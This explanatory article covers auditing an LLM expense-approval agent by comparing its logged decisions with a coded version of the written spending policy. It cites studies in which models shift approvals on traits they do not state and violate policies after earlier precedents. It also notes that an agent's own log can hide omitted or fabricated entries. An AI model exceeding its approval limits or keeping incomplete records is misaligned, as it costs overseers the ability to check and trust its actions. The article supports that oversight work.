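# Recovering the Rule a Deployed Approval Agent Follows from Its Approval Rates

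## What is a learned decision boundary, and why can it differ from the written rule?

A learned decision boundary is the line between the cases an automated system tends to approve and the cases it does not. The term comes from machine learning, where engineers fit a system to data and then look at where its answers change. It is useful now that companies let AI agents decide on requests for money, such as expense claims, card purchases and refunds. In such an agent, a large language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text) reads each request and acts on it. The company gives the agent a written rule, for instance to approve anything up to $500 and pass the rest to a manager, but the agent's decisions may follow a somewhat different rule that nobody wrote down. An auditor can try to recover that unwritten rule from recent decisions by measuring how often the agent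 approves different kinds of requests and comparing those rates with what the written rule requires.

A conventional program that compares an amount with 500 approves $499 and refers $501 every time, and anyone can read the comparison in its code. A language model has no such line of code. It reads the policy and the request as text and writes its decision as text, so finding the amount at which it stops approving requires measuring its behaviour.

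### An approval agent at work

PYMNTS's *Ramp Launches AI Agents to Automate Corporate Procurement* (2026) reports that Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, released its first AI agents in July 2025. Ramp's expense reviewer, Policy Agent, applies a customer's expense policy to every card transaction and reimbursement. According to Ramp's *Policy Agent Overview*, the agent takes in the policy text, the merchant's name, the amount, date and currency, the receipt, the employee's note on business purpose, and company records such as department, role and office. It can also use recent expense history. Ramp's *Set Up Policy Agent* explains that Ramp's software converts the customer's own policy document into the structured text the agent receives.

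The agent then gives one of three recommendations. "Approval recommended" means that the expense clearly complies with the policy, and "Rejection recommended" means that it clearly violates it. "Requires review" covers cases where the agent is uncertain or lacks context, or where the policy requires a human decision. Ramp's *How To Build Agents Users Can Trust* explains that the company chose categories over confidence scores because language models output nearly the same confidence, 70–80%, for almost everything. An auditor therefore sees a category for each request but no usable probability.

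Ramp's *How 1,000+ teams automated expense reviews* gives the example of a seat upgrade on a flight receipt. If the policy does not mention upgrades, the agent sends the expense to a person and flags the gap. The finance controller then adds a rule that allows upgrades under $200 for specific roles, with a private note defining those roles as vice-president and above. The agent can then approve a vice-president's $150 upgrade by itself.

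The agent's recommendation becomes an approval only where an approval workflow, the company's own sequence of review steps, allows it. Ramp's *Use Policy Agent for approvals* lists the conditions a company can set: an amount (such as below $1,000), certain departments or roles, and low-risk merchants or categories. Automatic approval may be on from the start for new businesses that keep the default workflows. Businesses with custom workflows decide where to enable it, and human reviewers can always overrule the agent. If an audit finds that approvals stop abruptly at $1,000, the cause may be a fixed workflow condition rather than the model.

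Ramp, the vendor, reports that early customers cut manual reviews by about 85% at "99%+ accuracy", that the agent fully handles more than 65% of approvals inside Ramp, and that customers catch seven times more out-of-policy spending while people review only 10–15% of transactions. Accuracy depends heavily on what counts as the right answer. Ramp's engineers found that finance teams often approve reasonable expenses that are not strictly within policy, so they built test sets in which their own staff settled the correct decision for each case. The agent's score on those sets could differ a good deal from its score against what managers actually approved.

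### Putting the two rules in symbols

Let *x* stand for one request, with all the facts the agent sees about it. The **written rule**, or specification, is the policy text that the agent is meant to apply. It can be treated as a function *s*(*x*):

- *s*(*x*) = 1 if the rule lets the agent approve the request;
- *s*(*x*) = 0 if it does not;
- *s*(*x*) has no value if the rule is silent, as with the seat upgrade before the controller's edit.

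The value for a single case is the **expected decision**: approve, do not approve, or no answer. "Do not approve" includes refusal and **referral**, which passes the request to a person.

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the agent can answer the same request differently on two occasions. Its behavior is therefore described by a probability, *p*(*x*), that it approves request *x*. The **learned boundary** is the set of requests for which *p*(*x*) = 0.5. If everything except the amount stays fixed, the boundary is normally a single amount, the **cutoff**, at which the agent changes from mostly approving to mostly not approving.

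The value one half is less arbitrary than it looks. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) put mortgage applications to a language model and allowed it only two answers, approve and deny. The model gives each possible answer a score, and the experimenters counted an approval when the "approve" score *a* exceeded the "deny" score *d*. The standard conversion from scores to probabilities gives

*p* = *e*ᵃ / (*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵈ) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* − *d*)),

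which equals one half exactly when the two scores are equal. A deployed agent that writes out several sentences before its verdict offers no such pair of scores. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) defines the boundary formally for whole generated texts and concludes that computing it exactly is infeasible in practice, since the possible texts are far too many. That leaves estimating it from decisions.

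The basic estimate is the **approval rate**, approvals divided by all requests decided in a group. Auditors usually compute it for a **slice**, the logged decisions that share stated values, such as Marketing software requests in one region. The expected rate for a slice of *n* requests is the average of their approval probabilities, (1/*n*) Σ *p*(*xᵢ*), so it depends on both the agent and the **request mix**, the composition of the group's requests. A department that mostly asks for $2,000 laptops will have a low approval rate even if the agent follows the written rule exactly.

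A **departure** is a systematic difference in a slice between the agent's decisions and the expected decisions. A single odd decision does not count. **Over-approval** means approving cases the rule does not let the agent approve, and **under-approval** means refusing or referring cases the rule does let it approve. An auditor can find and test departures with a **surrogate**, which is a simple, readable model fitted to reproduce the agent's decisions, and a **replay**, which runs a logged case through a copy of the agent again, unchanged or with one fact altered.

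An agent's decision boundary may not be a clean line. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, gave several models up to 256 labelled points on a plane and asked them to label a grid of 2,500 more. Even in the simplest task, where a straight line separated the two classes, the models' answers were fragmented, with patches of one label inside the other's region. This happened even where accuracy on test points was high. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and were given only coordinates, so the result is a poor guide to how irregular a current agent's boundary would be for expenses. It is still a reason to treat a cutoff as a summary of how the agent tends to decide.

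### Where a learned boundary comes from

"Learned" is used loosely here to cover four sources: the model's trained weights, its reading of the policy text, its stored memory, and its earlier decisions in the same session. Only training is learning in the strict sense, but all four can change where approvals stop.

The **trained weights** are the numbers inside the model that training sets, and they carry tendencies that no policy mentions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. For each trait under test, another model rewrote an application in two versions meant to differ only in that trait, and the researchers counted how often the decision flipped each way. All seven models shifted their approvals on at least one trait that they seldom gave as a reason, by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Two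 models approved formally worded applications 3.3 and 4.4 points more often, and five favoured women. The method's main weakness is that a rewrite can alter more than the trait it targets, and the filter meant to catch this was imperfect. Still, an auditor who reads only the agent's explanations would miss a shift of a few points on tone or gender that those explanations don't mention.

The model's **reading of the policy text** matters because the same rule can produce different behaviour when it is worded differently. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) told programming agents to put a marker comment in every function they touched, and phrased the instruction in four ways. Claude Opus 5 complied in 78% of cases when the instruction was direct and in 64% when it began with "if". For the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, compliance fell from 72% to 36%. Tsuchida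 and colleagues suggest that a conditional instruction is easier to overlook because the agent must first judge whether the condition holds. Spending limits are conditional too, so an approval agent may overlook them in the same way. However, the study tested only one instruction, with one sentence per phrasing, so its percentages should not be applied to expense approvals.

The format of a written policy also affects decisions. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a study of a filter that stops coding agents from leaking data, compared a policy in ordinary prose with the same content in JSON, a notation for structured data. The filter was 6.1 points more accurate with prose, but it raised fewer false alarms with JSON (1.3% against 3.0%), so switching to JSON made the filter more permissive rather than only adding random errors.

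A model can misread a policy in a specific way. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), a model flagged 11 of the 13 known exceptions to lending policy in a set of 11 applications. In one of the two misses, it recognised the exception but still passed the application as compliant because the application already mentioned it, apparently treating disclosure as permission. Ramp's *Policy Suggestions & the Policy Agent* acknowledges a more general gap between what a company intends its policy to enforce and what the agent can reliably determine from the wording and the transaction details.

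An agent with **stored memory** keeps past cases and retrieves similar ones as examples for a new request. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that the closer the retrieved case was to the new one, the more closely the agent repeated the old output, including its mistakes. Their agent for querying hospital records answered 16.9% of questions correctly with a fixed store of checked examples. The figure fell to 13.0% when the agent saved all its own results, right or wrong, and rose to 38.9% when it saved only correct ones. The experiment used a small model from 2024 and did not involve expense approvals, but the mechanism would carry over to any approval agent with such a store, so one mistaken approval of a $700 software licence would become the example for the next. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) examines agents that also distil their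 past cases into general lessons, and how errors pass into those lessons.

**Earlier decisions in the same session** can have a similar effect. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* that 13 models became more likely to release a restricted item after correctly releasing a similar one.

An approval rate looks the same whichever of these is at work. Rates can locate a boundary, and finding its cause takes other methods.

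### How high accuracy hides a wrong boundary

Suppose an agent applies a limit of $800 where the rule sets $500, and is otherwise faultless. It errs only on requests between the two amounts. Its accuracy is therefore

accuracy = 1 − (share of requests between $500 and $800).

Most expense requests are far from the limit. A $30 lunch is below both limits and a $2,000 laptop is above both, so either limit gives the right decision. If one request in a hundred falls between the two limits, where they give different decisions, the agent gets all of those wrong and still scores 99%. A figure like Ramp's "99%+" therefore doesn't show whether the boundary is in the right place or $300 off.

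If the higher limit applies to only one department, averaging over all departments makes the errors an even smaller share of the total. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) found a similar effect in content moderation, where two versions of a policy prompt had similar overall accuracy but differed across policy categories. Detecting a wrong boundary therefore requires examining decisions near the limit, separately for each group that might have its own limit.

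### An invented example

The following case is invented, and so are all its numbers. A company's written rule is: approve up to $500, refer anything above. Its agent decides 12,000 requests over 12 weeks, from 8 departments, in 6 spending categories and 4 regions. The agent follows the rule, with three exceptions:

- **(a) Marketing software.** In the US, the agent approves software requests from Marketing up to $800. Between $500 and $800 this is over-approval.
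- **(b) Euro amounts.** The agent judges euro-area requests by the number in euros, so the limit there is €500, or $550 at $1.10 to the euro. A request for €480 is worth $528 and should go to a person, but the agent approves it. (This fault is not Ramp's: Ramp checks dollar limits against the converted amount.)
- **(c) Travel.** From week 9, after a model update, the agent approves travel only up to 400 in the request's currency. A $450 train booking that it would have approved in week 8 now goes to a manager, which is under-approval. For euro requests the new travel limit is €400, or $440.

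Some exceptions are harder to find than others. Eight departments, six categories and four regions make 192 combinations, and exception (a) applies to only one of them. If requests were spread evenly, that combination would contain about 63 of the 12,000, and only those between $500 and $800 would reveal the exception. Exception (b) applies to every department in the euro area, but only within a $50 range. Exception (c) begins after the first eight weeks, so an approval rate for the whole period mixes two different rules. Where (b) and (c) overlap, in euro-area travel requests, (c) replaces (b).

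A real auditor would know none of this and would have only the written rule and the log of 12,000 decisions. In the later sections, we try to find the three exceptions using only those two sources.

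## How is each logged decision compared with the written rule?

An auditor compares each logged decision with the decision expected under the written rule for the same request. The agent's log records what the agent saw and decided. The auditor usually has to compute the expected decision by turning the policy text into a program and running it on every row of the log.

### What a log row must hold

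Each row should hold one decision rather than one request, because an agent may decide the same request several times. Ramp's agent reassesses an expense when the employee adds a receipt or a note. According to Ramp's *Edit your policy when using Policy Agent*, the agent also re-evaluates, by default, up to 200 related expenses that nobody has reviewed yet when a new policy version is published. If the new assessment overwrote the old one, the auditor could no longer see what the agent decided under the earlier policy.

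The following row is invented and belongs to the invented company introduced above.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Decision | Request 07412, first decision |
| Amount | €480.00, tax included |
| Other facts the agent saw | Sales; office equipment; euro area; receipt; employee's note "second monitor" |
| Dates | Bought in week 5, submitted in week 6 |
| Agent's decision | Approve |
| Agent's stated reason | "Within the limit of 500" |
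| Model version | The one in use before the week 9 update |
| Policy version | 1 |
| Session and position | Session 318, 14th request |
| Human override | None |

The comparison must use the facts the agent had when it made the decision. If an employee moves from Marketing to Sales in week 7, an auditor who takes her department from the current staff directory will put her earlier software requests in the wrong slice.

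Some relevant facts never reach the agent. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested five models on company tasks and, in one condition, gave them the general rules but withheld details such as which files were only for the HR department. Without such details, an agent can break a policy it would otherwise have followed. To learn the agent's rule, the auditor should compute the expected decision from the facts the agent saw. A separate column for the true facts will show violations caused by missing information.

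The log needs a separate field for human overrides because managers follow their own rules. Ramp's *It's time to rewrite your expense policy for AI* describes approvers who sign off on a $200 dinner against a written cap of $75 because nobody checks the policy. A log that kept only the final outcome would mix the managers' rule with the agent's. Ramp's activity feed lists overrides separately, next to the agent's recommendation, its rationale, the policy text it cited and the policy version. Ramp's description of the feed doesn't mention a model version, so an auditor may have to ask the vendor when the model changed. The log also records the session and each decision's position in it, because an agent's previous decisions in a session can influence the next one.

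Even a detailed log may not be enough to check a claim about an agent. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Yue Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapts the conditions that professional auditors set before agreeing to examine a statement. A claim is auditable if it specifies the policy and version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent follows the expense policy" gives no version, period or record. "Every request the agent approved in weeks 1 to 12 met version 1 of the policy, according to the agent's log and the payment ledger" comes much closer to meeting these conditions.

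That claim includes the payment ledger because an agent's own log can't show that a decision is missing from it. Yue Zhao and colleagues prove this for a simple model in which the audited party can leave out entries. In that model, an honest history and one with an unlogged violation can produce identical logs, so no sound test can declare the claim supported from the log alone. Digital signatures don't help, since they protect only the entries that exist. In one experiment that Zhao and colleagues cite, a cryptographic chain over an agent's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the agent's software flagged all 28.

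The payment ledger covers only approvals, because a refusal or referral produces no immediate payment. If some refusals or referrals are missing from the log, the approval rates calculated from it will be too high. The auditor should therefore also match the log against the expense system's list of submitted requests.

The log must also include the details that determine an action's effect. Yue Zhao and colleagues note that a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, sets seven minimum fields for an agent's audit record. These include the action requested but not its arguments. An approval log that met only that minimum could record that the agent approved a payment but omit the amount.

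### Which text is the rule?

A company may have more than one version of its policy in use at once. Ramp keeps the document that employees see, and sometimes sign, separate from the one its agent applies. Editing the agent's document doesn't update the employees' version or notify them of the change. Administrators can also add notes that only they and the agent can read.

Ramp may widen the gap when it converts an uploaded policy. It can remove text it treats as unhelpful for enforcement and add rules from the company's travel settings, and it ignores images and hyperlinks. A meal limit that appears only in a picture of a table would therefore not reach the agent.

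The auditor should code the agent-facing document, including its hidden notes, because the audit concerns the text the agent is meant to apply. In the seat-upgrade example described earlier, an auditor with only the employee handbook would find that the agent approves upgrades only for vice-presidents. The auditor might then report that the agent had picked up this exception by itself, although the finance controller wrote it. Comparing the agent-facing and employee-facing texts is still worthwhile, but it tests how well the company communicates with its staff, not whether the agent follows its rules.

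The written policy alone may also be incomplete. Ramp's agent treats a field the policy requires, such as the attendees of a dinner, as optional if the company's settings don't require employees to fill it in. The auditor therefore needs a copy of those settings from the period under audit.

An auditor can also go wrong by using an old version of the rule. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of workplace agents, includes a supervisor who asks an assistant on 19 October to approve a payment of 86,400 if it is within her limit. Her limit was 100,000 in the January approval table, but a later notice cut it to 50,000 from 15 October, so the assistant should register the payment and leave approval to the finance manager. An auditor who coded the January table would make the same mistake as a careless agent and count the approval as correct.

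### Turning the text into a program

For the invented company, let *a* be the amount requested and *r* the number of dollars per unit of its currency. The program for "approve up to $500, refer anything above" is then

- *s*(*x*) = 1 if *r* × *a* ≤ 500;
- *s*(*x*) = 0 if *r* × *a* > 500;
- *s*(*x*) has no value if the amount or currency is missing.

Writing even these three lines forces several choices.

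| Choice | Possible readings | A request on which they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Currency | Convert to dollars, or compare the bare number | €480, worth $528 |
| Tax | Apply the limit before tax, or to the total | $480 plus $40 tax |
| Boundary | "Up to $500" includes $500; "below $500" doesn't | Exactly $500 |
| Split purchases | Judge each request alone, or add related ones | Two $300 purchases from one shop on one day |
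| Date | Use the limit in force at purchase, or at submission | Bought before a change in the limit, submitted after it |

The invented company's wording defines only the boundary, and its finance team decides the rest. The limit applies to each request separately, using the total with tax, converted to dollars. The rule didn't change during the 12 weeks, so the choice of date makes no difference.

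An auditor should get these answers before looking at the agent's decisions, because an auditor who has seen the decisions may be tempted to pick whichever reading makes the results look tidy. If nobody can settle a reading, the auditor can write one program for each reading and run every request through both. When the two programs return the same answer, that answer is the expected decision, and when they differ, the request has no expected decision.

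Split purchases have a close parallel in traffic law. Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, describes an experiment in which 52 programmers each independently wrote a program to count speeding violations in the same hour of driving data. According to a passage from the researchers' paper quoted on Slashdot, an automated system can sample a car's speed continuously, so the programmers had to decide how to treat a long run of readings above the limit. Such a run could be one offence or dozens. Two purchases of $300 may likewise be two permitted requests or one forbidden request for $600.

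Translating a longer policy into code can also go wrong when conditions are combined. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports an automatic translation of an airline's cancellation rules. Under the original rules, a customer's reason for cancelling mattered only if they were cancelling on the basis of travel insurance, which was one of several ways to qualify. The code required an accepted reason for every cancellation, so it blocked customers who qualified in another way. Code for an expense policy that requires "a receipt or a manager's note" would contain the same kind of error if it required both.

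Some limits also depend on outside data. Ramp's own policy allows 10% above the US government's daily travel rates, which differ by city. To code such a rule, an auditor needs the rates that applied on each date.

### Cases on which the rule is silent

Written policies often leave out spending limits. Ramp, which sells a tool for writing expense policies, reports that among 10,000 of them, only 66% include a daily cap for meals and only 7% include an allowable amount for flights. If a policy sets no limit on fares, an agent doesn't break a fare limit by approving a $900 flight.

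Cases that the written rule doesn't cover need their own label. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a test of office agents, gives its approval agent separate outcomes for no applicable rule, missing documents and technical failure. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), by contrast, checks customer-service tests by treating any act as a violation unless the policy explicitly states it or a required procedure implies it. That may suit an agent that should do nothing without permission. In an expense audit, however, it would count every approval the policy doesn't cover as over-approval, blaming the agent for gaps the company left in its policy.

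A rule can also cover a case without determining the decision. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) measures how much people with different jobs and values would disagree on whether a concrete action fits a written statement. An auditor can test a term such as "reasonable hotel" the same way. If several members of the finance team review the same $310 booking and split evenly on whether it qualifies, the rule has no single answer for it.

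Sometimes the policy deliberately allows two answers. In one set of fraud cases, the default for medium risk is suspension, but the investigator may choose a warning instead, so either decision complies.

Requests without an expected decision never count as errors, but they should stay in the log because the agent's approval rates on these requests show what rule it applies where the company supplied none.

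### The agreement table

Once every row has an expected decision or a "no answer" label, each row goes in one cell of a small table. All the examples except the seat upgrade are from the invented company.

| Written rule | Agent approved | Agent did not approve |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Agreement: $320 hotel | Under-approval: $450 train booking in week 9 |
| Do not approve | Over-approval: $700 Marketing software in the US | Agreement: $2,000 laptop |
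| No answer | Rule silent, approved | Rule silent, not approved: seat upgrade under a policy that doesn't mention upgrades |

The auditor then computes two rates for each slice:

over-approval rate = over-approvals / requests the rule does not let the agent approve

under-approval rate = under-approvals / requests the rule lets the agent approve

The over-approval rate depends heavily on its denominator. Suppose a slice holds 200 requests, 20 of them over the limit, and the agent approves 10 of those 20. Over-approvals are 5% of the slice, but the agent approved half of the requests that the limit should have blocked. Rhodes and Singer (2026) make a similar point in *BMMS*, a suite of compliance measures. They argue for reporting a profile rather than one score, because a single score doesn't show how the system got it.

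The table does not distinguish refusal from referral, so the log should also keep the agent's exact answer. An agent that rejects a $700 request outright matches "do not approve" but still breaks a rule that requires it to refer the request to a manager.

### One violation and a pattern

A single row can prove that the agent broke the rule. In a constructed example from Yue Zhao and colleagues, a firm claims that a person approved every email with an attachment that its agent sent outside the firm in March. One email without a valid approval contradicts the claim, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, the firm would need evidence that the log captured every such email and that each one complied. If an email's approval record was lost, the verdict for that email is "undecidable", because the approval may still have been given. The researchers haven't tested the method on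 a real agent, but the same logic applies to spending. One approved $700 request refutes the claim that the agent never approves more than $500.

A single over-approval reveals little about the rule the agent follows, because only rates over many cases can separate a lapse from a different rule. If an agent respects the $500 limit but slips at random on 1% of the requests above it, the chance of at least one over-approval in 100 such requests is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so we'd expect to see one even though the agent has the right limit. Random slips would be a very poor explanation if the agent instead approved nine out of ten Marketing requests between $500 and $800 and none of 100 similar requests from other departments.

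### Errors in the auditor's own program

This comparison assumes that the expected decisions are right. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, checked nine public benchmarks that test whether AI systems apply written rules to cases. They found faults in the answers listed as correct and in the procedures for comparing them with the systems' answers, both of which an audit also needs.

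In a set of 300 tax problems, the form required taxpayers to enter zero if the result of a subtraction was negative. The program that produced the reference answers skipped this step. In one problem, it carried −1,090 forward and calculated a refund of $387, when the taxpayer owed $703. Correcting this error changed 27 of the 300 answers and raised the scores of all three models that Xiao and Cai tested, by 15, 20 and 25 problems.

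Faults in the grader for another tax test distorted the scores far more. The grader deleted decimal points before reading an amount, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and marked the answer wrong. It also rejected every answer when the correct tax was zero. When Xiao and Cai fixed both faults and regraded the same responses, the number of accepted answers per model rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91.

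Other errors were harder to spot because the final answers looked right. Xiao and Cai screened 618 reference programs whose outputs all passed the benchmark's own check, and found discrepancies in 20. One program counted a taxpayer's father twice as a dependent and left out the taxpayer's own allowance. The mistakes cancelled, so the total was still $4,000. An auditor should therefore check intermediate values, such as the converted dollar amount, as well as the final label.

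In a scheduling test, requests could be at most one hour apart. The checking code applied that limit only to tasks labelled "tight", but these tasks were labelled "tight priority", so the code applied its default limit of 24 hours. An expense audit could easily fail the same way if the policy refers to "Marketing" and the log to "Marketing US".

Another benchmark left unanswered questions out of its average. When Xiao and Cai counted those questions as zero, one model's score fell from 58% to 47%. An audit would do the equivalent if it excluded every request on which the agent crashed and did not report the exclusion.

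Xiao and Cai show what kinds of error occur but give no overall error rate, because they chose accessible benchmarks and often examined selected cases, with AI assistance and no domain experts. An auditor therefore can't use their results to estimate how often to expect these errors.

A mistake in the coded rule affects every similar case in the same way, so it looks just like a departure by the agent. If the auditor coded "below $500" instead of "up to $500", the agent would appear to over-approve requests for exactly $500 in every department. A coding mistake can also conceal a real departure. If the auditor of the invented company forgot to convert euros, the program would classify €480 as an approval, matching the agent's decision, and exception (b) would not appear in the results.

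To check the program, a second person can code the policy independently and compare the two versions on every row. Rerunning the same program won't help, since it will repeat its own mistake. Both versions should also give the right answer on a few cases worked out by hand, such as $500.00 and $500.01, or €454 ($499.40) and €455 ($500.50). The auditor should then read a sample of the rows where the agent and the program agree, as well as rows where they differ.

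### Letting a language model judge the log

Some conditions are hard to code, such as whether an employee's note gives a genuine business purpose. For these, an auditor might ask a language model to read the record and the policy. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of doing this on 900 records of agents performing tasks such as booking travel and handling email. In one, a model reread the full record for each policy. In the other, a model that had seen no policy wrote a short factual account of the record, called a ledger, and a reader then checked each policy against the ledger alone.

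Scripts supplied the correct verdicts for the main tests. The researchers scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model rates a random violation as more suspicious than a random compliant record, where 0.5 is guessing. One benchmark had policies that combined several facts, such as "do not email anyone the user didn't mention". On these policies, a 12-billion-parameter model scored 0.71 from the full records and 0.78 from the ledgers. A 31-billion-parameter model also scored 0.71 from the full records. With the false-alarm rate held to about 10%, the ledger method caught 60% of these violations and the larger model caught 45%.

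The models did better on plain spending limits. For a policy against total payments above $100, all three models had an AUC between 0.92 and 0.99. Nagarajan and colleagues also edited policies slightly to reverse the correct verdict, for example by moving a purchase limit from one cent above the largest total in the record to one cent below it. The ledger reader judged both versions correctly in 88% of pairs, the small model with full records in 60%, and the larger one in 92%.

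The accuracy of the comparison depends heavily on which details the ledger keeps. One version merged ten purchases into a single line and lost the amount needed to check a spending policy. For policies that depended on what a message said, reading the full record was more accurate than using the ledger. For policies about a single action, a simple script that listed each action with its amounts and recipients did better than the ledger when the log recorded those details.

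These were fairly small models, and a stronger one may well judge more accurately. Still, ordinary code should check amount limits, because it applies them identically to every row. For conditions that require reading, the auditor should check a sample of the model's verdicts by hand in each slice. If the model misses 40% of violations, over-approval will look rarer than it is. If it misses more violations in one department than in another, the results will show a difference between departments that the agent did not produce.

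## What do approval rates by department, category and region show?

A table of raw approval rates mostly shows what each group asks for. To see where the agent departs from the written rule, an auditor must subtract the approval rate that rule would have produced on the same requests. The differences can show a very different pattern from the raw rates, as in the figures below for three departments of the invented company. They cover only US requests other than travel, so neither the euro fault nor the travel change affects them.

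| Department | Requests | Approved | Approval rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 2,000 | 1,500 | 75% | 73–77% |
| Engineering | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 37–43% |
| Marketing | 1,000 | 700 | 70% | 67–73% |

Engineering's approval rate is at least 30 points lower than any other department's. An auditor using only these rates might wrongly report that the agent is harsh on engineers and overlook Marketing, which does need a closer look. The narrow intervals don't prevent these mistakes, because they account for chance but not for differences in what the departments request.

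### How uncertain is a rate?

Even if the log is complete, a slice's approval rate only estimates the agent's tendency, since the agent could answer the same requests differently another time. The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals, which the statistician E. B. Wilson introduced in 1927. If the agent approves a share *q* of *n* requests, the interval runs between the two values of

[*q* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

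where *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval contains every true rate that a standard test would not reject given the observed count. For 9 approvals in 10 requests, it runs from about 60% to 98%. So an agent that approved nine of ten over-limit requests in some slice may approve nearly all such requests, or not many more than half.

The simpler textbook formula, *q* ± *z*√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*), gives 71% to 109% for the same ten requests. If the agent approves all ten, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the rate is certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested both formulas on simulated results with known true rates and 3 to 100 cases each. With 100 cases, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals contained it about as often as their stated confidence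 level, even in small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses Wilson intervals for yes-or-no results, after tests on synthetic and real evaluation data.

When a slice contains no approvals, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on the true approval rate. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no approvals in *n* independent requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. No approvals in 60 requests is therefore consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%, and doesn't establish that the agent never approves such requests.

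These formulas assume that decisions are independent, but those in an agent's log may not be, because an early approval in a session can influence later ones, and one employee may submit the same kind of request every week. A rough correction divides the number of requests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of requests per session and *ρ* is the correlation between decisions in the same session. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 requests in ten sessions of ten give the auditor about as much information as 18 independent requests. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual adjustment for such clusters also gives unreliable intervals in small samples. They prefer a Bayesian model that estimates a separate rate for each cluster and an overall rate.

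### Subtracting the expected rate

For each department, the auditor can calculate the expected approval rate, which is the share of requests that the written rule lets the agent approve. This doesn't require knowing the agent's own probabilities.

| Department | Within the $500 limit | Expected rate | Observed rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 1,500 of 2,000 | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Engineering | 400 of 1,000 | 40% | 40% | 0 |
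| Marketing | 600 of 1,000 | 60% | 70% | +10 points |

Engineering has a low approval rate because 600 of its 1,000 requests are above the limit. The agent treats them exactly as the rule requires. Marketing has 100 more approvals than the rule allows, although its 70% approval rate looked unremarkable next to that of Sales. Splitting Marketing's requests by category shows that all 100 are for software costing between $500 and $800, which falls under exception (a).

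Let *dᵢ* be 1 if the agent approved request *i* and 0 if it didn't. Over the *n* requests with an expected decision,

observed − expected = (1/*n*) Σ (*dᵢ* − *s*(*xᵢ*)) = (over-approvals − under-approvals) / *n*.

Requests the rule doesn't cover must be excluded from both rates. Marketing had 100 disagreements in 1,000 requests, which gives a Wilson interval of about 8% to 12%. In the other two departments, which had 500 and 600 requests above the limit, the agent approved none of them, so by the rule of three its over-approval rates there could still be as high as about 0.6% and 0.5%, respectively.

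A difference of zero doesn't prove that the agent followed the rule, since the formula subtracts one kind of error from the other and a slice with 50 over-approvals and 50 under-approvals also gives zero. In the invented company's euro-area requests, the euro fault produces over-approvals and, from week 9, the travel change produces under-approvals, so the errors partly cancel in a table by region. The auditor should therefore print the over-approval and under-approval rates beside the net difference for each department, region and category.

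The size of the difference is also a poor measure of how far the boundary has moved. If Marketing had submitted 5 software requests between $500 and $800 instead of 100, the difference would have been about half a point, though the agent's limit would still have been $800. Pooling the three departments likewise reduces the difference to 2.5 points.

### Comparing groups without an expected decision

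Sometimes there is no expected decision to subtract, because the written rule may not cover the request or an outside researcher may never have seen the rule. The analyst then has to compare groups with one another while holding the mix of requests equal, and there are several ways to do that.

The simplest method is to compare approval rates within amount bands. In the invented company, the agent approves every request up to $500 from all three departments. Above $500, it approves none from Sales or Engineering and 25% from Marketing (100 of 400). This comparison assumes that requests within a band are alike, which is doubtful for a band that holds both a $600 licence and a $2,000 laptop. Narrower bands contain more similar requests but fewer of them, so the intervals around the approval rates widen.

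**Standardisation** combines the bands into one figure per group by applying each group's band rates to a common request mix. Of the 4,000 requests from the three departments, 62.5% are within the limit and 37.5% are above it. With that mix, Sales and Engineering would both have an approval rate of 62.5%, and Marketing would have 0.625 × 100% + 0.375 × 25%, or about 71.9%. This removes Engineering's apparent disadvantage without requiring any knowledge of the rule. The calculation assumes that a group's rate within each band would stay the same if its request mix changed. Marketing's 25% rate above the limit would not, because it depends on what share of those requests are for software below $800.

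In the classic demonstration, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study in autumn 1973. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives the figures for the six largest departments, which had a wider gap when combined.

| Department | Men's admission rate | Women's admission rate | Men who applied | Women who applied |
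|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments, yet their overall rate was 15 points lower. About half the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most applicants, but only 7% of the women did. Such a reversal between the parts and the whole is known as **Simpson's paradox**. (The popular story that the figures led to a lawsuit is false, according to *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016).)

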